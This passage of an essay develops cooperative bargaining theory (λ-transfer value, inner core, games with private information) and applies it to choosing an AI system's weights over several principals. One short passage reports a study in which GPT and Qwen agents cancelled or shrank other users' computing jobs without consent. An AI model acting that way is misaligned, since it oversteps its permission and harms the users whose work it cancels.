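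- Look for parties with the same preferences and the same opportunities, and compare their weights and payoffs. If they differ, start the search again with equal weights for those parties.
- Start the search from several different lists of weights, including some with a very low weight for each party in turn. In Shafer's economy this finds the stable solution as well as the unstable one. In Roth's game every successful search ends at equal thirds, so the conflict with stability is not an accident of the starting point.
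- Change the numbers that describe a party's alternatives, and see whether its payoff responds. Party 3's payoff in Roth's game should depend on whether it can offer a partner 0.49 or 0.01, and under the λ-transfer value it doesn't.
- Compute the range of weights that the inner core allows, and see whether the fair weights lie inside it. At p = 1/4 the range for party 3 ends at 1/3 and the fair weight is 1. If the fair weights do lie inside the range, compare the outcomes too. Equal weights pass both tests in Shafer's economy, but the fair outcome pays party 3 1/12 and the stable one pays it nothing.

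## When the parties have private information

The calculations so far treated the feasible sets V(S) as known. Usually each party knows more than the others about what it wants or can do, and may gain by misreporting it. De Clippel (2002), in *Values for Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, gives the example of a sale. The item is worth nothing to the seller. To the buyer it is worth 90 with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, and only the buyer knows which. Trading in both cases would create an expected surplus of 78. But if the seller charges 90 when the buyer reports a high value and 30 when the buyer reports a low one, the buyer will always report a low value.

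Each possible state of a party's private information is a type, so this buyer has a high type and a low type. An agreement is now a mechanism, a rule that turns the parties' reports into a decision or a lottery over decisions. It must satisfy a truth-telling constraint for every type, which means that reporting honestly gives that type at least as much, on average, as any false report. The revelation principle justifies looking only at such mechanisms, because the parties can achieve any equilibrium outcome of another procedure through a mechanism in which everyone reports honestly.

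These constraints have a cost. The seller does best by charging everyone 90, which earns 72 and loses the sale to the low type.

A coalition may also no longer have a single feasible set. Forges and Serrano (2011) point out in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* that what its members can achieve depends on how much they tell each other. The members might share all, some or none of what they know, and each case gives a different V(S). The difficulty disappears if the parties sign an agreement before anyone learns their private information, because they can then compare average payoffs.

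### Weights for types

An efficient mechanism maximises a weighted sum of the types' expected utilities, with a weight λ(t) for every type t of every party, subject to the truth-telling constraints. The constraint that stops type t from claiming to be type s has a multiplier α(s|t), which measures how much the weighted sum would rise if the constraint were slightly looser. The multiplier is zero unless t is indifferent between telling the truth and claiming to be s.

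The virtual utility of type t from a decision d combines the weights and the multipliers. If the parties' types are independent and p(t) is the probability of type t, it is

v(d, t) = (1/p(t)) × { [λ(t) + Σ α(s|t)] u(d, t) − Σ α(t|s) u(d, s) },

where both sums run over the party's other types s. The first term gives extra weight to a type that is tempted to lie. The second subtracts what the decision would be worth to other types who are tempted to imitate t. An efficient mechanism chooses, for every combination of types, a decision with the largest sum of virtual utilities. Myerson (1982), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, describes virtual utility as exaggerating the difference between a type and the false types that "jeopardize" it.

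In the sale, suppose that the high type always gets the item and the low type gets it with probability q. By claiming to be low, the high type would get 60q more than the low type does, since the item is worth 60 more to it. Its payoff H must therefore be at least L + 60q, where L is the low type's payoff. The seller receives the rest of the expected surplus:

72 + 6q − 0.2L − 0.8H.

When the constraint holds with equality, q = (H − L)/60, and the seller's payoff is 72 − 0.3L − 0.7H. These efficient outcomes therefore lie on a plane with weights of 0.3 for the low type, 0.7 for the high type and 1 for the seller. The types' probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so the low type's weight is 0.1 above its probability and the high type's is 0.1 below. This difference of 0.1 is the multiplier on the high type's constraint. The same relationship holds whenever the parties can make side payments. In *On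 the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments* (Salamanca, 2018), a type's weight equals its probability, plus the multipliers on the constraints that stop other types from imitating it, minus the multipliers on the constraints that stop it from imitating them.

The virtual utilities are now

- v(d, high) = u(d, high)
- v(d, low) = 1.5 u(d, low) − 0.5 u(d, high)

The low type's virtual utility from getting the item free is 1.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 90 = 0. Selling to the low type creates a real surplus of 30 but adds nothing to the virtual total, because each such sale makes lying more attractive to the high type. The low type therefore need not get the item, even though its weight is one and a half times its probability. A large weight on a type does not reliably indicate that the type will do well.

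The number of weights also grows. Ten parties with five types each have 50 weights and 200 multipliers, and their mechanism must specify a decision for almost ten million combinations of reports. The weights also depend on p, so a change in the others' beliefs about a party can change them even if the party's preferences stay the same.

### A helper who gets nothing

Myerson extended the λ-transfer value to these games in a 1984 paper. He treats virtual utility as transferable in every combination of types and computes the Shapley value of each resulting TU game. A mechanism is a solution if it is efficient and gives every type its expected Shapley share in virtual utility. The analyst must now find multipliers as well as weights that make this possible. Forges and Serrano report that a solution always exists. They also note that the smaller coalitions' plans serve only as threats, which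 need not be truthful or fair.

De Clippel tests this value by adding a broker to the sale. The broker creates no surplus but lets the three parties give the seller the whole surplus, 30 or 90, without relying on the buyer's report. The truth-telling constraints then no longer limit the grand coalition, so their multipliers are zero and the buyer's weights return to 0.2 and 0.8. At those weights, the buyer and seller can reach 78 without the broker, the same total as all three parties together, by giving the item to the buyer for nothing. The broker therefore seems to add nothing, and Myerson's value is 15 for the low type, 45 for the high type, 39 for the seller and 0 for the broker. The example works like the banker game, with private information in place of losses in transfer.

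The broker receives a positive payoff when we average over all orders of arrival. If the buyer arrives first, the seller second and the broker last, the seller could get only 72 without the broker. The broker raises this to 78 and keeps the extra 6. The broker gets nothing in the other five orders, so its average is 1 and the seller's falls to 38. The buyer's payoffs stay the same, which seems right because only the seller needs the broker's help.

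### Harm that the weights conceal

The value can also fail to account for harm. In an example by Salamanca, a project costs 10 and any two of three parties can carry it out. It is worth 10 each to parties 1 and 2. To party 3, it is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and only party 3 knows which. If parties 1 and 2 work together, they split the cost equally. A pair that includes party 3 can divide it in any proportion by using a lottery to decide who pays.

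Parties 1 and 2 can get 5 each by working together, but party 1 should expect less with party 3 as a partner. Party 1 would get 9.5 on average if it could dictate the terms, and 0 if party 3 could. If each has an equal chance to dictate, party 1 gets 4.75 on average. This falls to 4.5 if party 3 can lie, because party 1 then does best to insist that party 3 pay everything, and so loses the low type as a partner. Since party 3's secret makes it a worse partner, we would expect it to get less than the others.

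Myerson's value does not reflect this disadvantage. The efficient frontier includes the outcome in which parties 1 and 2 share their 10, and also the outcome in which party 3 gets the project free. If the high type's weight is its probability, 0.9, these two outcomes have the same weighted sum only if the low type's weight is 0.2, twice its probability:

0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.

Counting the low type's gains double makes every pair worth 10 whatever party 3's type is, so the three parties look identical. Each gets 3.33, which for the low type is an actual gain of 1.67. When party 3 is the low type, its pair with party 1 reaches 10 only if party 1 pays the whole cost and gains nothing. As in Roth's game, party 3's share is based on a total that it could not share fairly with a partner.

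Salamanca's alternative generalises Harsanyi's value by requiring every coalition's threat to be equitable in virtual utility. Party 1 and the low type must then settle for 3.33 each in virtual terms, a total of 6.67 instead of 10. A stricter version also requires the threats to be truthful:

| | Parties 1 and 2 | Party 3, high type | Party 3, low type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's value | 3.33 each | 3.33 | 1.67 |
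| Salamanca's value | 3.39 each | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Salamanca's value, truthful threats | 3.42 each | 3.33 | 0.83 |

The correction is in the right direction but small, and the low type bears all of it. Parties 1 and 2 would still do far better by leaving together. Salamanca admits that the intuition behind the example is open to disagreement, and recommends keeping both values.

Myerson's value and Salamanca's differ much more in a version of Roth's game in which party 1 privately knows whether the stakes are high or low. *A Comparison of NTU Values in a Cooperative Game with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca 2018) uses r, a number below 1/2, to measure how much party 3 can offer a partner. Under Myerson's value, every party gets 32 on average for any r. Under Salamanca's, party 3 gets 176r/3, which is 14.7 at r = 0.25 and 0.6 at r = 0.01. Signing before party 1 learns the stakes doesn't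 change the average payoffs under either value, so the difference comes from how the values treat threats, not from secrecy. Salamanca proves that the two values coincide when side payments are possible and no coalition's actions affect outsiders, because any coalition can then use money to make its threat equitable.

In the broker's game, Salamanca's value pays the broker only if threats must be truthful. If sales are split equally, the low-type buyer gets 15 and the high type gets 45. A high type who pretends to be low would get 75 from a sale, so to prevent lying, the pair can sell to the low type with a probability of at most 45/75, or 0.6. The pair is then worth 75.6, which is 2.4 less than if they always traded, and the broker gets a third of that difference, or 0.8. The seller and the buyer each contribute 0.4 on average, which Salamanca counts as a weakness because only the seller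 needs the help.

### When no equitable threats exist

Salamanca's solution does not always exist. Salamanca proves this with a four-party game in which no one has private information. Parties 1 and 2 can get 2 each by making a deal, parties 2 and 3 can get 1 each, and parties 1 and 3 can gain nothing together. As a group, these three can carry out only one of the two deals, or use a lottery to choose among the deals and doing nothing. With equal weights, balanced contributions require party 2 to get 1 more than party 1, and party 1 to get 1 more than party 3. Party 2 gets 1 more than party 1 only if the deal between parties 2 and 3 is certain, but then party 1 gets 1 less than party 3. Salamanca shows that no other weights produce a solution for the whole game either.

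Free disposal would solve this problem and is usually a harmless assumption, but with private information it can change what the parties are able to prove. Suppose party 3 in the project game can get the project free and then, if it is the high type, throw away 10 units of utility. This package is worth 5 to the low type and nothing to the high type. If a mechanism offers it only to those who report the low type, the high type has no reason to lie. The option to throw away utility seems useless, but it makes honest reporting easier and so enlarges the set of feasible agreements. An analyst therefore can't assume free disposal just to guarantee a solution.

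### Leaving without knowing who else is invited

A group that considers leaving also has to deal with its members' private information. Suppose that an item is either good, worth 4 to its seller and 6 to a buyer, or worthless to both. Each case is equally likely, and only the seller knows which it is. If both could see that the item was good, they would trade. But a seller with a good item wants at least 4, and a seller with a worthless one would accept the same price, so the buyer, whose average value is only 3, won't pay it. *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games* (Serrano and Vohra 2005) uses a general form of this example to explain Bhaskar Dutta and Rajiv Vohra's credible core, in which a group's objection counts only if its members have no reason to lie and the types it excludes have no reason to join. Not trading the good item is in the credible core, even though trading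 it would create a surplus of 2.

In Myerson's 2007 extension of the core, a mediator organizes the blocking and may choose the coalition at random, as in the inner core. As Forges and Serrano describe it, the parties first report their types to the mediator, and the probability of choosing each coalition may depend on those reports. A party invited to join a coalition can therefore learn something about what the others reported, because the mediator may issue the invitation only after certain reports.

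An example in Serrano and Vohra, adapted from one of Myerson's, shows what the random draw adds. A good item is worth 5 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, a bad item is worth 1 to the seller and 2 to the buyer, and each is equally likely. Under the original agreement, the seller sells a quarter of a good item for 1.3 or all of a bad one for 2.05. The mediator acts only if the seller reports a good item. With probability 0.25, the mediator draws both parties, who trade the whole item for 5.2. Otherwise, the mediator draws only the seller, who keeps the item.

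| | Original agreement | Mediator's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of a good item | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Seller of a bad item | 2.05 | 2.05, whether honest or lying |
| Buyer of a good item, when invited | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Buyer of a good item, over all draws | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The plan blocks the agreement, since the buyer prefers it when invited and nobody else objects. But this is a weak reason to call an agreement unstable. The last row shows that nobody gains on average. The buyer's gain of 0.6 comes entirely from leaving out the draws in which the seller walks away alone, just as the banker's did. If the mediator always invited the buyer and ran the same lottery within the pair, the buyer would be indifferent. Serrano and Vohra note that the objection fails if every invited type must strictly gain.

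### How much an invitation may reveal

Serrano and Vohra also define two other cores. In the mediated core, the mediator proposes to a single coalition but uses the reports to decide when to ask for its votes. If two parties have two types each, for example, a mediator can pick out exactly three of the four combinations, which independent votes can't do. In the randomised mediated core, the mediator can also draw the coalition at random.

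The randomised mediated core is close to Myerson's core, but Kamishiro and Serrano (2008) identify a difference in *Information Transmission and Core Convergence in Quasilinear Economies*. In Myerson's core, the chance of drawing a coalition can depend only on its own members' reports, whereas in the randomised mediated core it can depend on reports from anyone the plan might involve. A coalition can therefore learn something from its invitation about the parties outside it. More plans can then block, so fewer agreements survive. Every agreement in the randomised mediated core is in Myerson's core, which is contained in the credible core.

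The difference matters in the large markets that Kamishiro and Serrano study, which consist of many independent copies of a smaller economy. Under some conditions, the randomised mediated core shrinks to the competitive outcomes that would arise if everyone knew everything. Myerson's core need not shrink to any set of competitive outcomes. The link between stable weights and market prices therefore holds under private information only if information can pass between the coalitions that the mediator might draw.

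It is harder to guarantee that a core is non-empty here than it was for the inner core. Vohra showed in 1999 that even the coarse core, in which coalition members share no private information, can be empty once truth-telling is a constraint, so the other cores discussed here, which lie inside it, can be empty too. Myerson proves that the 2007 core is non-empty for games with a balanced structure, independent types and side payments. Deterring blocking may require offering severance payments to parties who leave. Forges and Serrano add that the payments have to balance only on average, so an outside source must cover any shortfall in particular cases. They also find that Myerson's argument covers the randomised mediated core. Agreements in that core come with virtual-utility scales that generalise the inner core's weights, so testing for stability means considering every type's weight and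 every multiplier.

All these tests assume that if an attempt to leave fails, the original agreement takes effect using the reports already made, and nobody learns anything from the refusal. This is convenient for the theory but doubtful in a real negotiation, where a proposal to leave can reveal what the proposer knows. Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano (2022) partly relax this assumption with a "sequential core", in which parties use proposals to signal their own information or to draw out other people's.

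## Setting an AI's priority weights over its principals

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, perhaps two nations, that could build one AI system together or two competing systems separately. The parties an AI system serves are its principals, and its policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed. Critch proves that, if the principals can choose between policies by lottery, a policy is efficient exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities for some non-negative weights.

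*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) is mostly about principals who disagree on the facts. Suppose principal j starts with weight wⱼ and assigns probability Pⱼ to what the system has observed, given its actions. An efficient policy then gives that principal a weight proportional to wⱼPⱼ, so priority moves towards whoever predicted better. In the paper's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and all of it is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If they agree in advance that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. With equal starting weights, a red cake shifts the weights to 9:1 in Alice's favour.

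*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small agent of this kind, which moved around a grid with two goals, one for each principal. Principal 1 believed that every move would succeed, and principal 2 believed that one move in five would fail. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed towards principal 2's goal, then turned towards principal 1's after eight successful moves. By then the ratio of principal 2's weight to principal 1's had dropped to 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, of its starting value.

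These papers explain how the weights should change but not how to set the initial weights. Critch points out that serving one principal and ignoring the other is also efficient, but that no two nations would agree to it. A negotiation also has to account for what each principal could get without a deal.

The λ-transfer value could supply the starting weights. With two principals it is Nash's bargaining solution, so the weights must equalise the principals' weighted gains over their fallbacks (what each gets without a deal). If both fallbacks are zero, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If Alice could get 15 from a robot of her own, her gain from the bet is 12 and Bob's is 27, so her share of the weight rises to 27/39, or 0.69. The robot still behaves the same way, because any starting share between 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet. Alice's fallback affects who gets the cake only if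 it exceeds 21.

### What current proposals use instead

No published proposal appears to use either the λ-transfer value or the inner core to set an AI's weights over its principals. The closest work uses voting, Nash's solution, or the core of a game with side payments.

In practice, developers often set weights without deliberately choosing them. Many pool people's judgements of a language model's answers into a single measure of quality and train the model on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the resulting system follows an implicit aggregation rule, which depends on who supplied the judgements. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes making the choice explicit through voting. For example, if a developer trains a model on a written list of values, the people affected could elect the list as voters elect a committee. At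 present, according to the paper, the decision may be made by a company board.

Nash's solution is the usual choice in work on bargaining. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) steers an AI agent towards it when the agent proposes divisions that stakeholders can reject, because models trained on human negotiations tend to reproduce the inefficient deals people make. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses the same solution to judge compromises among several decision makers. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) finds that a weighted version, with the groups' weights as inputs, describes what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on outputs selected by groups with very different tastes.

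Nash's solution needs a fallback for each party. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), designers must specify these fallbacks but usually leave them implicit. Nash's solution also ignores what two principals could do together without a third.

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) divides payments among creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content. It favors the core over the Shapley value to avoid systematically underpaying any group of creators. Since the core can be empty, it uses the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. In the voting example with side payments, the least core pays (8⅓, 8⅓, 3⅓), leaving each pair 3⅓ short of what it could earn alone. A similar compromise might help when the inner core is empty, but a shortfall in weighted utility is harder to interpret than a shortfall in money.

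### What a group could do alone

To apply either rule, the principals have to settle V(S), what each group could secure without the rest. For a shared AI system, this depends heavily on the contract. If every principal has a veto over the system and nobody can build another, no group smaller than N can secure anything, and the λ-transfer value reduces to Nash's solution. If two of three principals may leave with a copy of the trained model, they can secure nearly everything the three could together. If they may leave but the third can withdraw its data or money, they can secure an amount between these extremes. The weights can therefore depend more on the contract's terms about who keeps the model than on what the principals want.

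There is some evidence on how well separate systems do. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one AI agent acting for several users with a team in which every user had an agent of their own. The users' requests competed for something they shared, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The single agent did better on average in all four settings:

| Setting, with Claude Opus 5 | Single agent | Separate agents that could talk |
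|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, value of completed work | 64% of the optimum | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% of the optimum | 81% |
| Urgent clinic bookings, facts spread over several calls | 84.6% success | 70.2% |

In the fourth setting, which involved shared orders and bookings, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

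These results suggest that principals who fall back on separate agents would lose a lot, which is an argument for sharing a system, but they don't imply any particular weights. If separation hurts every principal equally, it increases the gain from agreement but doesn't change their relative positions. The scores are mostly group totals, whereas V(S) requires each principal's own payoff. Two principals who leave together could also share a new agent, so the losses would arise mainly between their agent and the third principal's.

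Such estimates can also go out of date quickly. With better instructions, the clinic teams of Claude Opus 5 reached 95.3 per cent over all scenarios, against 84.3 per cent for the single agent. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine agents a different number was enough to raise one model's average from 6 to 7.25 completed jobs out of a possible eight. Principals who had based their weights on the poorer performance would have had to recalculate them.

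A principal's payoff from acting alone may also depend on whether the others cooperate. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies compromises between agents who can't communicate, and gives an example with three parties. If all three pursue their own interests, they get (5, 5, 15). Parties 1 and 2 can do better by cooperating, which gives them 8 each and leaves party 3 with 5. If the analyst takes 15 as party 3's fallback, the core is empty, because no plan gives the parties (8, 8, 15). With a fallback of 5, the outcome (8, 8, 5) is in the core. A fallback of 15 would credit party 3 with a payoff it gets only when the other two don't cooperate.

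### Threats

A fallback may also include harm that one principal could do to another. Treutlein has a two-party game in which both parties get 3 if each does what is best for itself, and (4, 4) is available by agreement. Party 2 also has a hostile action, which would leave party 1 with −3 and party 2 with 2. Applying Nash's solution with three different fallbacks gives:

| How the analyst sets the fallback | Fallback | Agreement | Party 2's weight relative to party 1's |
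|---|---|---|---|
| Each party acts in its own interest | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | 1 |
| Each party commits to its best threat | (−3, 2) | (2.5, 4.75) | 2 |
| Each party gets what it can guarantee | (−3, 3) | (2, 5) | 2.5 |

Nobody carries out the hostile action in any of these agreements, but counting it as a threat doubles party 2's weight. Party 1 then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if they had never negotiated and each had looked after itself.

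Guaranteed payoffs are worst for party 1 here, even though they sound cautious. They assign party 1 the −3 it would get if party 2 attacked and party 2 the 3 it could get by not attacking, but these can't both happen. The calculation with threats at least counts what party 2 would lose by attacking.

Harsanyi extended threats to any number of parties. Each coalition S prepares for a conflict with everyone else, choosing the plan that maximises

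Σ λᵢuᵢ over the members of S − Σ λⱼuⱼ over everyone else,

while the others try to make the same quantity as small as possible. What S would get in this conflict becomes its bargaining position. The calculation treats a plan that costs an opponent one weighted unit as being as good as one that earns S a unit. With two parties, a costless way to reduce the other's fallback by one weighted unit is worth half a unit in the final agreement. This holds even if the threat consists of sabotaging the other's AI system or releasing its private data.

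Treutlein gives two reasons against fallbacks of this kind. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it, so the threat works only if that party can commit to it in advance. Also, rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion, in which case the threat shouldn't count when measuring the gains from a deal. Treutlein instead suggests assuming that outsiders make whatever efficient agreements suit them, even ones that hurt the party in question, but never harm it as a tactic. If each party's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, this assumption guarantees a non-empty core.

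This seems the most sensible of the available assumptions for a shared AI system. It lets a principal claim credit for a rival system it would have reason to run, but not for one whose purpose is to damage the other principals. The two may be hard to tell apart, since a useful rival system can also do damage.

### How outside options move the weights

Even without any hostility, an outside option can take a lot of weight away from those who lack one. In the first ball example, parties 1 and 2 could secure x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 without party 3. If the limit is c instead of 1, with c between 0 and 1, their Shapley share becomes 1/3 + cm/6 each, where m is their weight, scaled as before. Setting this equal to m² gives

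6m² − cm − 2 = 0, so m = (c + √(c² + 48)) / 12.

Party 3's weight is √(1 − 2m²), and on the ball the payoffs equal the weights:

| c | Parties 1 and 2, each | Party 3 | Party 3's weight relative to theirs | Highest relative weight the inner core allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.89 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.479 | 0.77 | 3.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.643 | 0.415 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
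| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 1.4 |

The last column, which assumes equal weights for parties 1 and 2, shows that equal weights for all three parties pass the stability test at every value of c. Even at c = 1, parties 1 and 2 would get 1.155 between them under equal weights, and at most 1 if they left. The project could therefore keep them without lowering party 3's weight to one half. That drop comes entirely from Shapley's standard of fairness, which rewards parties 1 and 2 for the option of leaving, even though they have no reason to use it.

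Parties 1 and 2 therefore have a motive to create such an option. Raising c from 0 to 1 increases their payoffs by 0.089 each, so each would be willing to give up as much as 0.089 to build a second system that they never intend to run. If building it lowers each of their payoffs by 0.05, they still end up with 0.617 each, up from 0.577, while party 3 falls to 0.333 and the three together lose 0.165. Party 3 might respond by building one system with party 1 and another with party 2. If every pair can secure the same amount, equal weights pass the fairness test again, and everyone gets 0.577 minus whatever they gave up to build the systems.

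For states, a second system might be a national AI programme that continues alongside a joint one. Critch wants joint projects in order to avoid a race between competing systems, but a weighting rule that rewards credible alternatives would encourage part of that race. The principals could agree to count only the options that existed before negotiations began, although this would encourage them to build early. Using the inner core without the fairness test weakens the motive to build alternatives but doesn't remove it. A new option has no effect as long as the agreed outcome stays in the inner core, but a large enough option can push the outcome out.

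### Weights that leave the choice open

Even agreed weights may leave the AI with a tie, as they did in the voting example. Another of Treutlein's games has three parties, and each can use its resources in different ways:

- Party 1 or party 2 can produce 3 for itself, 2.5 each for parties 1 and 2, or 2 for everyone.
- Party 3 can produce 3 for itself, or 0.5 each for parties 1 and 2.

Each party gets 3 if it looks after itself. Treutlein shows that Nash's solution, (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), is not in the core, because parties 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating with each other. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core.

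Suppose that a shared AI system controls all three parties' resources. At the weights (1, 1, ½), the guaranteed payoffs give the following λ-game:

| Group | Largest weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Party 1 or party 2 alone | 3 |
| Party 3 alone | 1.5 |
| Parties 1 and 2 | 10 |
| Party 3 with party 1 or party 2 | 4.5 |
| All three | 11.5 |

Party 3 adds 1.5 to every group it joins, so its Shapley share is 1.5 and its payoff is 3. The other two get 5 each. The λ-transfer value at these weights is therefore (5, 5, 3), which is also in the inner core.

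But Nash's solution has the same weights. Its weighted sum is 4.33 + 4.33 + 2.83, which is also 11.5, apart from rounding. The weighted sum of (4, 4, 7), the result of using the resources of parties 1 and 2 for everyone's benefit, is 11.5 too. The frontier is flat between (5, 5, 3) and (4, 4, 7), so an AI with only these weights to follow could give party 3 anything from 3 to 7.

A small change in the weights helps only if the intended outcome is at a corner. With any weight for party 3 between ⅓ and ½, (5, 5, 3) becomes the only best outcome, and it still passes both the fairness test and the stability test. No small change in the weights selects Nash's solution, which lies in the middle of the flat stretch. Slightly lowering party 3's weight moves the AI to one end, and slightly raising it moves the AI to the other. Critch recognises the problem and suggests modifying the principals' utility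 functions slightly so that the frontier curves.

The principals can also specify the payoffs they want. If the target is x* and its weights are λ, they can tell the AI to maximise

Σ θᵢ log xᵢ, with θᵢ = λᵢxᵢ*.

The target is then the asymmetric Nash solution for the bargaining powers θ, and no other outcome ties with it. All the target payoffs must be positive. The variable xᵢ is principal i's expected utility under the whole policy. Applying the logarithm separately to the result of each decision would change the principals' attitudes to risk and could lead to a different policy. In a small problem, it is simpler to store the lottery. For Nash's solution, the AI would use the resources of parties 1 and 2 for everyone with probability ⅔, and for those two parties alone otherwise.

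### Bargaining power and moral weights

A principal might object that the calculation has nothing to do with whose interests matter more. People who think an AI should count everyone's interests equally will see it as giving higher priority to principals who have more power.

An advantage of Shapley's λ-transfer value and the inner core is that they need no outside scale of utility, because their outcomes don't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. The outcome under fixed equal weights depends on those units, so anyone who proposes equal weights has to say which units count as equal, and this requires a moral judgement about how to compare people's gains.

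One common convention sets each party's worst available outcome at 0 and its best at 1. In the voting example, where plan x gives (10, 10, 0) and plan y gives (0, 0, 15), equal weights on this scale amount to (1, 1, ⅔) in the original units. The AI then chooses x and party 3 gets nothing, whereas the λ-transfer value gives it 5, so an egalitarian convention can treat the minority worse. Someone can also manipulate the convention by adding an option that is much better for one party than any existing one, which lowers the scaled value of everything else that party might get.

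Stability provides a different kind of argument. Critch writes that the question of whose values a jointly owned system ought to serve is moot unless sharing is attractive enough to each party, because otherwise the system will not exist. Equal weights can fail this test even if the units really are comparable. In Treutlein's three-party game, they lead to (4, 4, 7), which has the highest total, 15, but parties 1 and 2 would rather leave and have 5 each, and party 3 would then get 3. If they are free to leave, insisting on equal weights doesn't help party 3. With equal weights for parties 1 and 2, the stability test caps party 3's weight at ½.

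That argument justifies lowering a party's weight only as far as the stability test requires. In the ball example it justifies no reduction, since equal weights are stable at every c. A reasonable procedure is to choose weights on moral grounds, check the resulting outcome against every group's options, and change the weights only if some group would leave. This makes the inner core a constraint on moral weights rather than a source of them. The case for the λ-transfer value is weaker, because it would reduce party 3's payoff even when nobody was going to leave. Principals might still prefer it if they reject every proposed scale for comparing their utilities and want a single answer.

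Neither rule protects people who are affected by the system but have no control over it. Suppose two companies own an AI whose decisions affect a town. Under the inner core, the companies together must get at least the largest weighted sum they could reach by ignoring the town, so the town gets only what it can get without lowering their sum below that level. The λ-transfer value may give the town something, as it did the party who owned nothing in Shafer's economy. But critics regarded that result as a mistake, and the rule doesn't always produce it. In the modified ball example, party 3 had nothing to offer, and its weight and payoff were zero.

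A rule could require the owners to guarantee the town a minimum. In the modified ball example, a minimum of 0.3 for party 3 would leave parties 1 and 2 with 0.675 each instead of 0.707. They would then have a reason to abandon the shared system and build one without the guarantee. The minimum is stable only if it also binds any system they build after leaving, which would usually require a law rather than a term in the shared system's contract.

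### New principals, new options and early exits

Adding a principal changes everyone's weights. Suppose parties 1 and 2 share a system that can reach any payoffs with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and they get 0.707 each. Party 3 offers computing power that would let the three of them reach x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ≤ 1.44. Parties 1 and 2 can still run the old system without party 3, and no other group can secure anything. The λ-transfer value gives parties 1 and 2 0.821 each and party 3 0.305. Party 3's weight is 0.37 times that of each other party. Parties 1 and 2 both gain, so they have a reason to admit party 3.

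A principal may also gain by splitting in two. If two firms must both consent to a project and can divide its proceeds in money, the Shapley value gives each of them half. If one firm splits into two subsidiaries whose consent is also needed, the three parties get a third each, so that firm's share rises from a half to two thirds. The utility weights stay equal throughout, so someone monitoring only the weights would miss the change. The agreement therefore has to define who counts as a principal before it applies any formula, and shouldn't give each new legal entity a separate veto.

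If a group loses an option, the principals need not revise an inner-core agreement that is still feasible. They should repeat the stability test when a cheaper model, a new supplier or a change in the law makes it easier for some group to leave. Recalculating the λ-transfer value after every such change would track the principals' bargaining positions more closely, but it would also give them a reason to keep improving those positions throughout the life of the system.

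Principals may want to leave even when nothing has changed except what the AI has observed. Desai and colleagues recognise that a principal who is losing the bet "may be tempted to end cooperation". At each step of their grid experiment, they ran 100 simulations in the world the losing principal believed in to estimate how much reward it still expected. Principal 2 remained optimistic until the agent turned towards the other goal, when its expectations fell sharply. When they placed the agent in a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero at once and it had nothing more to gain from the agent.

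A stability test at the outset doesn't check whether anyone would want to leave later. Once Alice and Bob see a red cake, Bob expects nothing and would leave for any alternative worth more than 0. If they can't enforce the bet, the policy has to give the loser enough to stay. If either of them could leave with 5 after seeing the cake, the robot can split the cake evenly with probability ¼ and otherwise give all of it to the winner. On average, the winner then gets 27.5 and the loser gets 5. Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 27.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 25.25, which is 1.75 less than they would expect under a binding agreement.
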